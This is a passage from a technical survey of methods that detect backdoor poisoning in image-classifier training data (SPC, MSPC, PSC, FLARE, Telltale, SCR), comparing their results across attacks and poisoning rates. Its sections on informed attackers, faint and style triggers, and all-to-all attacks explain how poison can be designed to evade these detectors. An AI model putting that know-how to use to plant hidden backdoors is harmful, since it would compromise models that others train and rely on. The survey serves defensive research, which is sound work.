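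WaNet is an exception, because MSPC finds more of its poison at the lower rate even though the share of correct first flags also falls by nearly half, from about 21% to 12%. Chance is the best explanation. At 10% poison, MSPC found 87.9% of the poison on average, with a standard deviation of 17.0 points, which would fit two runs that found all of it and one that found about 64%. With three runs per setting, one bad run can move the average by more than ten points, so neither WaNet's gain nor Blend's loss is well established.

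The loss on Blend would still matter in practice. MSPC misses about 5 of 5,000 poisoned images at 10% poison, but about 420 of 2,500 at 5%. The smaller attack therefore leaves far more poison in the cleaned dataset, and 150 poisoned examples were enough for Qi and colleagues' patch attack on CIFAR-10.

Hou and colleagues tested PSC, which amplifies the model's parameters, at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. On CIFAR-10 test images, its AUROC stayed above 0.98 for BadNets, WaNet and BATT. They kept each attack's success rate above 80%, so the experiment covers small amounts of poison but not weakly learned triggers. Guo and colleagues' model with 0.4% poison would not have met that condition. Even the lowest rate, 2%, means 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, several times as many as an attacker may need.

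### Larger and fainter triggers

Some defences may fail against large triggers. One is ShrinkPad, which shrinks each image and pads its borders to disrupt the trigger. Guo and colleagues tested whether SPC has the same weakness by enlarging the BadNets and PhysicalBA patches on Tiny ImageNet. SPC's AUROC varied slightly but stayed above 0.93.

This result fits the mechanism, since a larger opaque patch gives the model more pixels to recognise and clipping affects each of them as before. Fainter triggers are harder for SPC, and the test of patch size doesn't cover them. It also used test images, so it provides little evidence about finding large triggers in a training set.

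*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) compares its own defence, TRIM, with others on CIFAR-10 with 7 × 7 triggers. One of these is FLARE, the dataset-cleaning detector by Hou, Luo and co-workers. FLARE reduced the success rate of BadNets from 99.0% to 8.1% and that of a physical attack from 97.8% to 4.9%. But it also reduced accuracy on clean images, from 82.3% to 49.8% under BadNets and from 89.1% to 29.6% under the physical attack. Losses this large, reported by a team with a competing method, would need to be reproduced by another team before they could be attributed to the size of the trigger.

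Opacity has a clearer effect. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025; not the team behind RPP) varied the trigger's intensity (its size or opacity) separately in the training data and at deployment. With full intensity in both, SPC had an AUROC of 0.96. Lowering only the deployment intensity to 0.7 reduced the AUROC to 0.62, while the attack success rate fell only from 99.65% to 91.62%.

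Clipping can explain a drop of this size. Suppose a patch of black and white pixels covers a part of the photograph where the pixel value is 0.6, and the intensity is the patch's opacity. At full opacity the patch hides the photograph, so its black pixels stay at 0 and its white ones at 1, whatever the multiplier. At an opacity of 0.7, the black pixels become $0.3\times 0.6=0.18$ and the white ones 0.88. The table gives the contrast between the black and white pixels after scaling and clipping, and includes a very faint patch for comparison.

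| Multiplier | Opacity 1.0 | Opacity 0.7 | Opacity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The slightly transparent patch still triggers the backdoor in the original image, but it disappears at three of the five multipliers. If the model changes its prediction at those three, the image gets an SPC of 0.4, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so it isn't flagged. On a darker part of the photograph, the pattern would stay visible at higher multipliers.

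In this comparison, the trigger was weaker only at deployment, so the drop to 0.62 applies to firewalls. The poisoned training examples still carried the full-strength trigger, so a defender scoring them would have an easier detection task.

In another experiment, closer to the training-set problem, Lin, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a mix of triggers at opacities 1.0 and 0.1, then tested the backdoor with triggers of different opacities. The attack succeeded 92.77% of the time at its weakest test opacity, compared with 10.61% for the best attack that used a single training opacity. An attacker therefore has reason to put very faint triggers into the training data. In the table above, a trigger of opacity 0.1 disappears at a multiplier of 3, so pixel scaling would probably have difficulty detecting those examples, even though the model has learned to respond to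 them. PSC might do better, because it leaves the image unchanged.

### Adaptive-Blend

Qi and colleagues built Adaptive-Blend to defeat detectors that look for clusters, but its partial triggers and correctly labelled overlay images also remove much of what a consistency test relies on. The attacker needs to control only some of the data. Pal and colleagues ran the attack with a poisoning rate of 0.3%, a faint Hello Kitty picture as the overlay, and correct labels on half of the images that carried the overlay.

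MSPC reached an AUROC of 0.905 on the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.041 over three runs. SPC reached 0.331 and STRIP scored even lower, so both tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than poisoned ones.

The result for anti-backdoor learning (ABL), an older method in the same comparison, hints at the reason. ABL flags the examples with the lowest training error early on, because triggers are usually quick to learn. Its AUROC was 0.897 for BadNets and 0.934 for Blend, but only 0.452 for Adaptive-Blend. The Adaptive-Blend poisoned examples were apparently no easier to learn than clean ones. This fits the idea that the model partly memorised them instead of relying on the overlay, in which case brightening would easily change their predicted labels.

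With its built-in threshold, MSPC found 90.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 12.0% of the clean ones. SPC has no built-in threshold. At the threshold of 0.5 that Pal and colleagues chose, it found 4.2% of the poisoned images and flagged 18.2% of the clean ones. If the poisoning rate refers to 150 examples with the target label, the numbers of flagged images are roughly as follows.

| Method | Poisoned images flagged | Poisoned images missed | Clean images flagged |
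|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | 6 | 144 | 9,070 |
| MSPC | 136 | 14 | 5,980 |

MSPC does much better than SPC, but only about one in 45 of the images it flags is poisoned. Although the false positive rate is close to the rates at 10% poison, the list of flagged images is much less useful here because there are so few poisoned images to find.

The mask also seems unlikely to have found the overlay. SPC's results suggest that the first round flags a handful of poisoned images among about 9,000 clean ones, so the mask would be fitted to a set containing almost no information about the trigger. As in the tests with 10% poison, there are about as many false alarms as clean images in the target class. MSPC may well have flagged most of that class and, with it, most of the poison, which would not show that the method can recognise weakly learned triggers.

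More poison makes the attack easier to detect. In Li and colleagues' tests with 1% poison, SPC found 72% of the Adaptive-Blend examples, though the data augmentation they used to strengthen the backdoor may also have helped.

### Attackers who know the detector

The teams behind SPC, MSPC and PSC each also tested their method against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. The table compares these results with those for the ordinary attack in that team's main tests. For PSC, it shows the worst result.

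| Detector | Attack | AUROC, ordinary attack | AUROC, informed attacker | What the informed attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPC | BadNets | 0.971 | 0.467 | Data and training |
| MSPC | BadNets-like patch | 0.951 | 0.955 | Data only |
| PSC | WaNet | 0.984 | 0.819 | Data and training |

In Guo and colleagues' test, the attacker changes the training objective so that the model stops giving the target label to brightened versions of triggered images. SPC then does slightly worse than chance. But random noise with a magnitude below 0.3, which had little effect on the ordinary attack, considerably reduced the success rate of this one, so Guo and colleagues argue that a defender could easily disable it with noise.

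Noise near 0.3 is strong for pixel values that run from 0 to 1, and Guo and colleagues don't report how it affects accuracy on clean images. Adding noise at deployment also doesn't identify poisoned training examples. Their sensitivity to noise could even hide them from other detectors such as RPP, which relies on the predictions for poisoned images surviving noise.

A data poisoner can't change the victim's training objective, so the attack as tested lies outside the training-set problem. But an attacker who controls only the data might get a similar effect by supplying extra examples, because the added part of the objective trains the model to give certain labels to certain images, as training data does. Guo and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment covers one attack on one dataset, but it was a strong test in that the attack directly targeted the score and defeated it.

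Pal and colleagues chose the attacker who matters most for dataset cleaning, one who can't influence training but has a poisoned model and the mask that MSPC learned for it. The attacker uses both to design a trigger with a low score. On that model, this trigger lowered the average MSPC of triggered images from 0.991 to −0.725, while the attack success rate stayed at 100%. This means the predicted label stayed the same at about 14% of multipliers, down from more than 99% and just below the 16% for clean images.

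Pal and colleagues then poisoned 10% of a training set with the new trigger and trained a fresh model on it, as a real victim would. MSPC detected the poison with an average AUROC of 0.9546. They suggest that a different mask may have worked on the new model, or that the trigger's ability to evade detection may have depended on the model they had designed it for.

The standard deviation printed with this result, 0.3333 over three runs, can't be right. AUROC can't exceed 1, so three scores that average 0.9546 are most spread out when two of them equal 1 and the third is 0.8638. That gives a standard deviation of 0.064, or 0.079 with the sample formula. A missing zero would explain the error, since 0.0333 is possible, but the paper gives no individual scores to confirm it.

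The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding because the attacker had only one try against one model. An attacker who could train several models might look for a trigger that scores low on all of them, which would be more likely to work on the victim's model too. An AUROC of 0.955 is also about what a detector would get by flagging the whole target class. If MSPC does that, the trigger's design matters little as long as the backdoor works, and the attack would fail even though MSPC had not recognised the trigger.

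Hou and colleagues again let the attacker control training. PSC works because amplifying the model's parameters changes its predictions for clean images, so this attacker trains the model to keep classifying clean images correctly under amplification. The attacker has to balance this aim against ordinary training, and Hou and colleagues tried four weightings of the two on CIFAR-10.

| Weight given to evasion | BadNets | WaNet | BATT |
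|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.992 | 0.947 | 0.986 |
| 50% | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| 10% | 0.995 | 0.931 | 0.982 |
| 1% | 0.996 | 0.819 | 0.979 |

PSC performs well against BadNets and BATT, which Hou and colleagues attribute to how it chooses which layers to amplify. The method amplifies more layers until the model makes enough errors on clean images, so a model trained to tolerate one amount of amplification is tested with a different amount.

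In the WaNet column, the attack unexpectedly did best when it put the least weight on evasion. This could be due to chance in training, or a light weighting might preserve the backdoor while a heavy one changes the model in ways that help the detector. Testing four weightings doesn't establish the attacker's best choice, so 0.819 may not be the lowest value this attack can reach. An attacker with full knowledge would also know the rule for choosing layers and could try to anticipate it.

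This test matters less for dataset cleaning than the other two. The attack requires training an altered copy of the network, and poisoned data alone can't make the defender do that, so the attack can't take place when the defender trains the scoring model on the suspect data. A more relevant test would let the attacker control only the data and search for triggers that stop producing the target label when amplified, as Pal and colleagues did for masked pixel scaling.

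## Attacks that do not fit the signal

An attacker can defeat a consistency test without knowing about it, because some backdoors never produce the signal that the test measures, however much poison the attacker uses. In most experiments so far, the trigger alone determined the label. An attacker can instead make the label depend on what the image shows, or use a trigger that the disturbance destroys.

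Hou and colleagues study the first possibility in *FLARE*, which they posted in November 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. They argue that several families of detectors all assume that the link from trigger to target label is simpler to learn than the images' ordinary features. Some of these detectors look for examples whose training error falls unusually fast. Others look for a small region that decides the prediction, or check whether the prediction stays the same under a disturbance.

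### Checking the assumption

Hou and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with BadNets and WaNet attacks. They ran each attack in all-to-one form, in all-to-all form (where a triggered frog is labeled "horse" and a triggered ship "truck"), and in untargeted form, with random labels.

During the first ten passes through the data, both all-to-one attacks quickly approached a success rate of 100%. The success rates of the other attacks stayed below the model's accuracy on clean images, and those of the untargeted attacks were close to zero.

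The team then used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. For all-to-one BadNets, the highlighting was concentrated around the trigger and totaled 174, compared with 508 for a clean image. For the all-to-all and untargeted examples, the highlighting spread over the rest of the picture and totaled between 513 and 559.

Scaling either the pixels or the model's parameters barely reduced the model's confidence in its original prediction for all-to-one BadNets, with a drop close to 0. For untargeted BadNets and the all-to-all versions of both attacks, the drop was close to 1, about as large as for clean images.

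These checks cover only two triggers, and the Grad-CAM figures seem to come from single images. The detection results are broader, and the table averages them over the seven attacks that Hou and colleagues ran in all three forms on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. It also gives the attack success rate after they removed the flagged images and trained a new model.

| Form of attack | Measure | Nothing removed | SPC | MSPC | PSC |
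|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | TPR / FPR | – | 88% / 21% | 93% / 13% | 100% / 7% |
| | Attack success | 99.5% | 27.8% | 30.1% | 0.3% |
| All-to-all | TPR / FPR | – | 20% / 23% | 13% / 15% | 17% / 3% |
| | Attack success | 84.0% | 76.0% | 81.0% | 77.2% |
| Untargeted | TPR / FPR | – | 9% / 23% | 10% / 13% | 7% / 6% |
| | Attack success | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.9% | 86.1% |

On all-to-all attacks, SPC and MSPC do slightly worse than a detector that flags images at random, which would flag the same share of poisoned images as of clean ones. PSC, which scales the model's parameters, still picks up a weak signal, but it leaves most of the poisoned images in the training set, and the attacks still work.

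For untargeted attacks, success apparently means any wrong label. A model that guesses randomly among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so a success rate of 86% means that the trigger makes the model's answers close to random. Some of these rates overstate the backdoor's effect. The untargeted Blend trigger has a success rate of 70% even on a model trained without poison, because the overlay makes the images hard to recognise.

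On Tiny ImageNet, none of the three methods found more than 4% of the poisoned examples in any all-to-all or untargeted attack. The all-to-all attacks succeeded on only 23–49% of triggered images, so the models may not have learned them well enough to produce a signal. Weak learning doesn't explain the failures on untargeted attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time.

### Why consistency breaks down

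Suppose that after a disturbance the model still responds to the trigger with probability $t$ and still recognises the object with probability $c$. A clean image then keeps its label with probability about $c$, and an image poisoned by an all-to-one attack keeps its label with probability about $t$. The test works if $t$ is much larger than $c$.

In an all-to-all attack, the model has to notice the trigger and also recognise the frog to predict "horse". If the two are independent, the probability is

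$$t\times c\le c.$$

With $t=0.9$ and $c=0.2$, for example, the prediction survives 90% of the time in an all-to-one attack, 18% in an all-to-all attack and 20% for a clean image. A very robust trigger can only bring the poisoned images level with the clean ones. (The formula ignores lucky errors, such as a model that misses the trigger and also mistakes the frog for a horse.)

Guo and colleagues' theorem for pixel scaling doesn't cover all-to-all attacks, because it assumes a single target label. In their proof, the pixels under the trigger make a scaled image more similar to poisoned examples than to clean ones. In an all-to-all attack, the poisoned examples carry every label in the dataset. A triggered frog labelled "horse" and a triggered ship labelled "truck" have the same trigger pixels, so those pixels don't help the model choose between the two labels. The model has to rely on the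 rest of the image, which scaling damages just as it damages a clean image.

The results for individual attacks on CIFAR-10 fit this account fairly well. Each entry gives the TPR and FPR.

| Attack | All-to-all, SPC | All-to-all, MSPC | All-to-all, PSC | Untargeted, SPC | Untargeted, MSPC | Untargeted, PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 20.4% / 19.9% | 11.7% / 16.8% | 7.6% / 5.8% | 7.6% / 23.0% | 9.4% / 10.5% | 7.1% / 7.3% |
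| Blend | 4.3% / 28.0% | 12.9% / 16.8% | 12.8% / 3.4% | 16.5% / 30.2% | 16.2% / 15.8% | 8.8% / 10.1% |
| Trojan | 28.6% / 28.8% | 15.4% / 16.1% | 26.2% / 5.2% | 10.1% / 21.9% | 11.1% / 8.6% | 3.0% / 0.2% |
| WaNet | 4.9% / 25.4% | 13.1% / 16.0% | 13.1% / 0.5% | 6.0% / 26.1% | 8.7% / 13.3% | 8.8% / 3.6% |
| IAD | 23.1% / 14.7% | 11.3% / 13.4% | 35.0% / 0.7% | 9.7% / 14.5% | 8.6% / 15.0% | 8.3% / 3.7% |
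| ISSBA | 33.1% / 18.9% | 12.5% / 14.8% | 13.1% / 0.5% | 7.8% / 21.4% | 9.8% / 15.4% | 9.0% / 8.4% |
| SIBA | 26.1% / 26.1% | 12.1% / 11.3% | 10.4% / 5.3% | 7.1% / 20.9% | 8.1% / 10.9% | 6.4% / 6.5% |

For all-to-all BadNets, Trojan and SIBA, SPC flags almost exactly the same share of poisoned and clean images, as the formula predicts for a trigger that survives brightening. For Blend and WaNet, whose patterns brightening can erase or distort, it flags far fewer poisoned images than clean ones. IAD and ISSBA don't fit, because SPC flags more of their poison than the formula allows. Their triggers differ from image to image and may carry some information about the label. (PSC's results for all-to-all WaNet and ISSBA agree to two decimals, which may be a copying error.)

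SPC fails to detect untargeted attacks for a different reason. Their labels are random, so the model has no rule to learn and can fit the poisoned examples only by memorising each one. If brightening an image disrupts this memorisation, the new prediction is unrelated to the random label and will match it about one time in ten. SPC's true positive rates of 6–16% are close to this. They are also lower than its false positive rates for all seven attacks, so SPC flags a smaller share of the poisoned images than of the clean ones.

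MSPC's results support the earlier suspicion that its mask tends to find a class rather than a trigger. MSPC flags 8–17% of both poisoned and clean images on CIFAR-10 and less than 0.7% of both on Tiny ImageNet, which is roughly the share of one class in each dataset. In all-to-all and untargeted attacks, poison is spread across all the classes, so flagging one class finds little of it.

### Triggers made of style

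DFST, the style-transfer attack, has a single target label, so the argument about all-to-all attacks doesn't apply to it. Pal and colleagues used sunrise-style poisoned images made by another team. The table shows the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with standard deviations over three runs.

| Method | What it checks | AUROC on DFST |
|---|---|---|
| SD-FCT | Features change under rotation and distortion | 0.886 (0.031) |
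| Anti-backdoor learning | Training error is low early on | 0.848 (0.041) |
| STRIP | Confidence survives blending | 0.768 (0.045) |
| MSPC | Label survives masked scaling | 0.575 (0.175) |
| SPC | Label survives scaling | 0.352 (0.032) |

The anti-backdoor learning result means that the model learns the poisoned examples faster than most clean ones. DFST therefore satisfies the assumption that Hou and colleagues identified, but pixel scaling still fails on it. For a scaling test to work, the trigger must be easy to learn and must also remain effective after the pixels are scaled.

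A sunrise style consists largely of colour and brightness, which pixel scaling changes. Suppose the style turns a grey pixel of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into a warmer (0.6, 0.5, 0.35). Doubling gives (1, 1, 0.7), a pale yellow, and tripling gives white, as it does for the original grey. Most of the multipliers in the test would remove the tint from such a pixel. A shared mask can't isolate the style either, because the style covers the whole picture.

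Pal and colleagues acknowledge that DFST may be a limitation of MSPC. They omit it from their detection rates at the built-in threshold, so it is unclear how much of this poison a defender would find. The large standard deviation suggests that the mask helped in some runs and not in others. It is also unclear why SD-FCT does so well, since rotating a picture doesn't change its tint. The style may include some layout, such as a brighter sky at the top, that rotation would disrupt.

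Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, tested BAAT, a related clean-label attack whose trigger is a semantic attribute of the image. One of the detectors they compared, PSBD, checks whether predictions change under dropout. It found less than 0.5% of the BAAT examples on each of three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it flagged 26% of the clean images. Dropout doesn't change the pixels, so clipping can't explain the missed examples. A trigger that resembles an ordinary feature may be as fragile under dropout as ordinary features are.

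### Triggers that work on only one class

A source-specific attack (also called a partial backdoor) changes the label only when the trigger appears on images of a class the attacker chose. The attacker adds cover examples, which are triggered images of other classes with their correct labels, to teach the model to ignore the trigger on those classes.

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues ran such an attack on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison and 2% cover examples. The trigger made the model label airplanes "automobile" 96.5% of the time, but affected only 2.3% of images from other classes. During training, the model's error was often higher on the poisoned examples than on the clean ones, so a detector that looks for low early error would tend to miss the poisoned examples.

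Source-specific attacks should reduce consistency for the same reason as all-to-all attacks. The cover examples and the poisoned airplanes have the same trigger pixels, so the model has to recognise the airplane before it predicts "automobile". The model has learned to ignore the trigger on recognisable ships and frogs, but there is still only one target label, so it may respond to the trigger once the picture is too distorted to recognise. Source-specific attacks might therefore be easier to detect than all-to-all ones.

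Neither Gao and colleagues' comparison nor Yang and colleagues' includes a method that scales pixels or parameters. The nearest evidence is Yang and colleagues' test of PSBD against TaCT, a source-specific attack. PSBD found 98% of the poison on CIFAR-10, but only 3% on CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and 9% on Tiny ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a source-specific attack doesn't always defeat a consistency test. The other two results are harder to interpret because the poisoning rates were much lower, at 0.5% and 0.2%, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10. PSBD also missed three quarters of the ordinary Blend poison on CIFAR-100 at a rate of 1%, so its failures against TaCT may be due more to the low poisoning rates than to the attack being source-specific.

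### FLARE: unusual activations from every layer

Hou and colleagues designed FLARE to handle all-to-all and untargeted attacks. It collects features from all of the scoring model's hidden layers and looks for a compact group of examples, without disturbing the inputs or the model and without using any clean data.

Every layer is worth checking because a model must detect the trigger before it can combine the trigger with the image's class. At the detection stage, all poisoned examples should have something in common, whatever their labels. Hou and colleagues plotted the features of individual layers. For all-to-all BadNets, poisoned and clean examples separated in the sixth and tenth layers, but the separation faded in deeper layers. For all-to-all WaNet, the separation was hard to see in most layers, so no single layer works for every attack.

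The method has five steps:

1. Convert each value in a layer's feature maps to a measure of how usual it is, using the mean and variance stored for batch normalisation.
2. Keep the most unusual value from each feature map and join these values into one long list per example.
3. Compress the lists to a few dimensions and group them by density.
4. Drop the last layers one at a time until the larger group is stable enough, because deep features split clean images by class.
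5. Split the dataset into two groups and flag the more stable one.

A group's stability here is the difference between the density level at which the clustering method first finds it and the higher level at which it breaks up. A group that appears at 0.5 and breaks up at 2.5 has a stability of 2.0. A looser group that also appears at 0.5 but breaks up at 0.9 has a stability of 0.4. Poisoned examples should form the tighter group because they share a trigger.

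In Hou and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLARE found at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in every all-to-all attack and flagged at most 0.3% of the clean images. It did nearly as well on untargeted attacks, except for WaNet, where it found 80.5%. Models retrained without the flagged images responded to the triggers about as often as models trained on clean data. The results held at poisoning rates as low as 2% in a test that included all-to-all and untargeted BadNets.

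FLARE depends on a stability threshold, which Hou and colleagues set to 0.02. Values from 0.01 to 0.03 worked equally well. But at 0.04, the false positive rate for the label-consistent attack jumped from 0% to 34%, and at 0.05 the rate for all-to-all BadNets jumped to 41%. A defender with unfamiliar data could not predict such a jump.

Yang and colleagues retested FLARE on single-target attacks, mostly with 1% or 5% poison, and got much worse results. Its average true positive rate was 41% on CIFAR-10, 53% on CIFAR-100 and 33% on Tiny ImageNet. The table lists the attacks for which FLARE found at most 2% of the poison, and the false positive rates for these attacks follow a pattern.

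| Dataset | Share of one class | FLARE's false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | WaNet 9.3%, BPP 9.8%, Adaptive-Blend 9.9%, BAAT 20.3%, COMBAT 21.1%, ISSBA 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | TaCT 0.1%, Adaptive-Blend 0.98%, BAAT 1.00%, WaNet 1.02% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | ISSBA 0.10%, WaNet 0.15%, Adaptive-Blend 0.49%, Blend 0.50%, TaCT 0.50%, BAAT 0.50% |

Most of these rates are close to the share of the data in one class, or a small multiple of it. FLARE seems to have separated one or more whole clean classes from the rest of the data and flagged them as the tighter group. Dropping the deep layers should prevent this. When Hou and colleagues left out that step in their tests, the false positive rate rose from 0% to 20.15%, which is about the share of two classes.

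Low poisoning rates can't explain all of the disagreement. Hou and colleagues report almost perfect detection of ISSBA at every rate from 2% to 10%, while Yang and colleagues detected less than 1% of it at 5%. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and differences in how the two teams trained their models could also matter. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes no all-to-all or untargeted attacks, so the evidence for FLARE on the attacks it was built for still comes from its own team's experiments.

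### Telltale: training error over time

Telltale, which Gao and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, records each example's training error after every pass through the data. It needs no separate clean dataset.

Plain error curves for poisoned and clean examples overlap heavily, and which is higher depends on the attack. Telltale therefore discards the part of each curve before training settles. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, this left roughly the last 28 of 120 training passes. A small neural network then compresses the remaining curve, and a Fourier transform converts the result into amplitudes and phases. Finally, a clustering method called DBSCAN groups examples that have enough close neighbours. It doesn't need the number of groups in advance, which matters because most datasets contain no poison and should form a single group.

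Every step seems to contribute. When Telltale used the whole curve instead of the last part, its detection of the BadNets examples fell from 99.9% to 90.2%. Without the Fourier transform, it found only 83% of the poisoned images and flagged 40% of the clean ones. The size of this effect is surprising, because a Fourier transform adds no information. The gain must come from using amplitude and phase as separate features, or from the change in scale, since DBSCAN uses a fixed distance.

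Telltale does well on source-specific attacks. With 2% poison and 4% cover examples on CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues compared it with two methods that use clean data:

| Method | Source-specific attack: TPR / FPR | Clean CIFAR-10: FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Telltale | 97.6% / 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Confusion training | 96.8% / 2.4% | 6.6% |
| ASSET | 73.4% / 37.5% | 37.0% |

It also found 98.7% of the poisoned examples in a source-specific attack on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, although the trigger was only partly source-specific because it affected 14% of images from other classes.

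Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needs only 25 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, Telltale found 96%, or 24 of the 25. Even at a false positive rate of 0.61%, the flagged images would include about 300 clean ones. (The paper also gives the detection rate as 95.52%, which is impossible for a single run with 25 images.)

The method isn't limited to image classifiers, because any model has a training error. Gao and colleagues found 94.7% and 97.3% of the poison in two audio datasets and 95.4% and 99.4% in two text datasets. They also tested a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, which has no classes. The attacker taught it to answer "50" whenever a white square appeared, and Telltale found all of the poison while flagging 0.04% of the clean images.

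One of the text experiments comes close to an all-to-all test. The trigger, a misspelled word at the end of a film review, switched the model's judgement from positive to negative or vice versa, which is what an all-to-all attack does when there are two labels. Telltale found 99.4% of the poison. Gao and colleagues regard all-to-all attacks as variants of the universal and source-specific types, but success with two classes doesn't guarantee success with ten or 200.

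### SCR: what clean examples can't explain

SCR, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses 30 trusted images per class. For each image it checks, it takes the features from a late layer of the scoring model and approximates them with a weighted average of the features of trusted images with the same label. The residual is the part that the average can't reproduce.

Suppose an image has only two features, and the trusted automobiles are at (2, 1) and (6, 1). For a suspect image at (3, 4), the closest weighted average of the trusted automobiles is (3, 1), which leaves a residual of (0, 3). For another suspect at (5, 4), the closest is (5, 1), which leaves the same residual. The two suspects are different images, but they deviate from clean automobiles in the same direction. An ordinary automobile at (4, 1.2) leaves a residual of only (0, 0.2).

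For each class, SCR estimates whether some of the residuals share a shift. It examines a class further only if its shift is far larger than the typical class's. In those classes, it flags the images whose residuals extend furthest in the direction of the shift, using the trusted images to set the threshold.

SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned examples on average across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Against the source-specific attack TaCT, it found 99.8% of them on CIFAR-10 and all of them on the other two datasets. It also found all of the BAAT examples, which PSBD and FLARE missed. It flagged no examples in clean datasets.

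SCR flags images only in classes that it identifies as suspicious, so its average false positive rates of 2.0%, 0.4% and 0.2% can correspond to much higher rates within those classes. If only the target class is flagged, these averages mean that SCR discards about a fifth of the clean target-class images on CIFAR-10 and more than two fifths on the other datasets. For TaCT on CIFAR-10, the false positive rate of 5.9% would correspond to nearly 60% of the class.

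Yang and colleagues limit SCR to attacks with one target label. This limit is hard to remove because SCR flags a class only when its shift differs from the median of all the classes by more than 10 times the typical distance from that median. If nine classes have shifts of around 0.10, typically varying by 0.01, a target class with a shift of 0.40 is 30 times the typical distance from the median, so SCR flags it. In an all-to-all attack every class contains poison, so all ten shifts might be around 0.40. SCR would then flag no classes and keep every poisoned image. Dropping the comparison between classes is impractical, because the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63% when Yang and colleagues tested it.

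## From scores to decisions: false alarms, removal and retraining

Every detector gives the defender a list of flagged images, and the defender must then decide what to do with them. The true and false positive rates alone don't show what fraction of the flagged images are poisoned, because that also depends on what fraction of the dataset was poisoned.

### What the list contains

The share of flagged images that are really poisoned is called the precision. With a poisoning rate of $\gamma$,

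$$\text{precision}=\frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\gamma\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this to the rates Pal and colleagues measured for MSPC, their masked pixel-scaling test. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and Tiny ImageNet has 100,000.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 10% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,020 | 42% |
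| CIFAR-10, BadNets, 5% | 2,500 | 2,500 | 7,885 | 24% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | 150 | 136 | 5,982 | 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets, 10% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 540 | 95% |

Precision is so low for Adaptive-Blend only because the training set contains so little poison. The detector flags a poisoned image 7.5 times as often as a clean one, compared with 6.4 times for BadNets at 10%. The false positive rate would have to fall from 12% to about 0.27% for half of the images flagged for Adaptive-Blend to be poisoned.

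A list with 2% precision is still somewhat useful. Someone who spends five seconds on each image could check all 6,118 flagged images in eight and a half hours, whereas the whole dataset would take almost seventy. This helps only if a person can recognise the poison. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *META-SIFT*. People were good at spotting attacks that change labels, though they still missed many poisoned images. For attacks that alter only the image and leave the label correct, they did little better than random selection.

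### Removing the flagged images

The simplest response is to delete everything on the list and train again. Pal and colleagues did this for nine combinations of dataset and attack, each with 10% poison. The table adds the share of the remaining data that is still poisoned, calculated from their detection rates. (For the label-consistent attack, this assumes that the 10% is a share of the whole dataset.)

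| Dataset and attack | AUROC | Poison left in the data | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 0.951 | 0% | 100% → 0.5% | 88.4% → 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Blend | 0.953 | 0.01% | 100% → 3.9% | 88.3% → 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 0.954 | 0.05% | 99.3% → 2.6% | 89.4% → 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 0.955 | 0% | 100% → 0% | 88.6% → 79.6% |
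| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.933 | 1.5% | 98.5% → 32.9% | 88.2% → 79.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, BadNets | 0.998 | 0% | 99.2% → 0.1% | 53.0% → 54.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, Blend | 0.993 | 0.2% | 99.8% → 32.4% | 53.2% → 53.6% |
| ImageNet subset, BadNets | 0.998 | 0% | 100% → 0.1% | 62.4% → 62.4% |
| ImageNet subset, Blend | 0.984 | 0.7% | 99.6% → 89.3% | 62.0% → 62.6% |

According to the paper's figures, the attack success rate after retraining was 0.52% or lower in only four of the nine cases, although the text states that retraining brought it below 0.52% for most attacks.

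The CIFAR-10 accuracies support the suspicion that MSPC flags the whole target class. If a model misclassified every image in one of the ten classes and stayed as accurate on the other nine, its accuracy would be 79.5% for Blend, 79.8% for Trojan and 79.4% for WaNet. The measured values are 79.3%, 79.6% and 79.4%.

This would also change what a low attack success rate means. A model trained without any images with the target label never predicts that label, so the attack fails even if the trigger still affects the model. For Trojan, the success rate was exactly zero in all three runs. Models normally misclassify a few triggered images as the target class, and those retrained after filtering with PSC, the parameter-scaling test, did so for 0.2–0.9% of them. A defender who retrains should therefore check the accuracy of each class separately.

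The three WaNet runs had a mean success rate of 32.9% and a standard deviation of 46.6 percentage points. With that mean, the standard deviation can be this large only if two of the rates are practically zero and the third is about 99%. So the backdoor disappeared in two runs and survived almost intact in the other. This fits the detection results, which suggest that MSPC found only about 64% of the WaNet poison in one run and left some 1,800 poisoned images in the data. A defender would normally go through this process once and would not know which outcome they had got.

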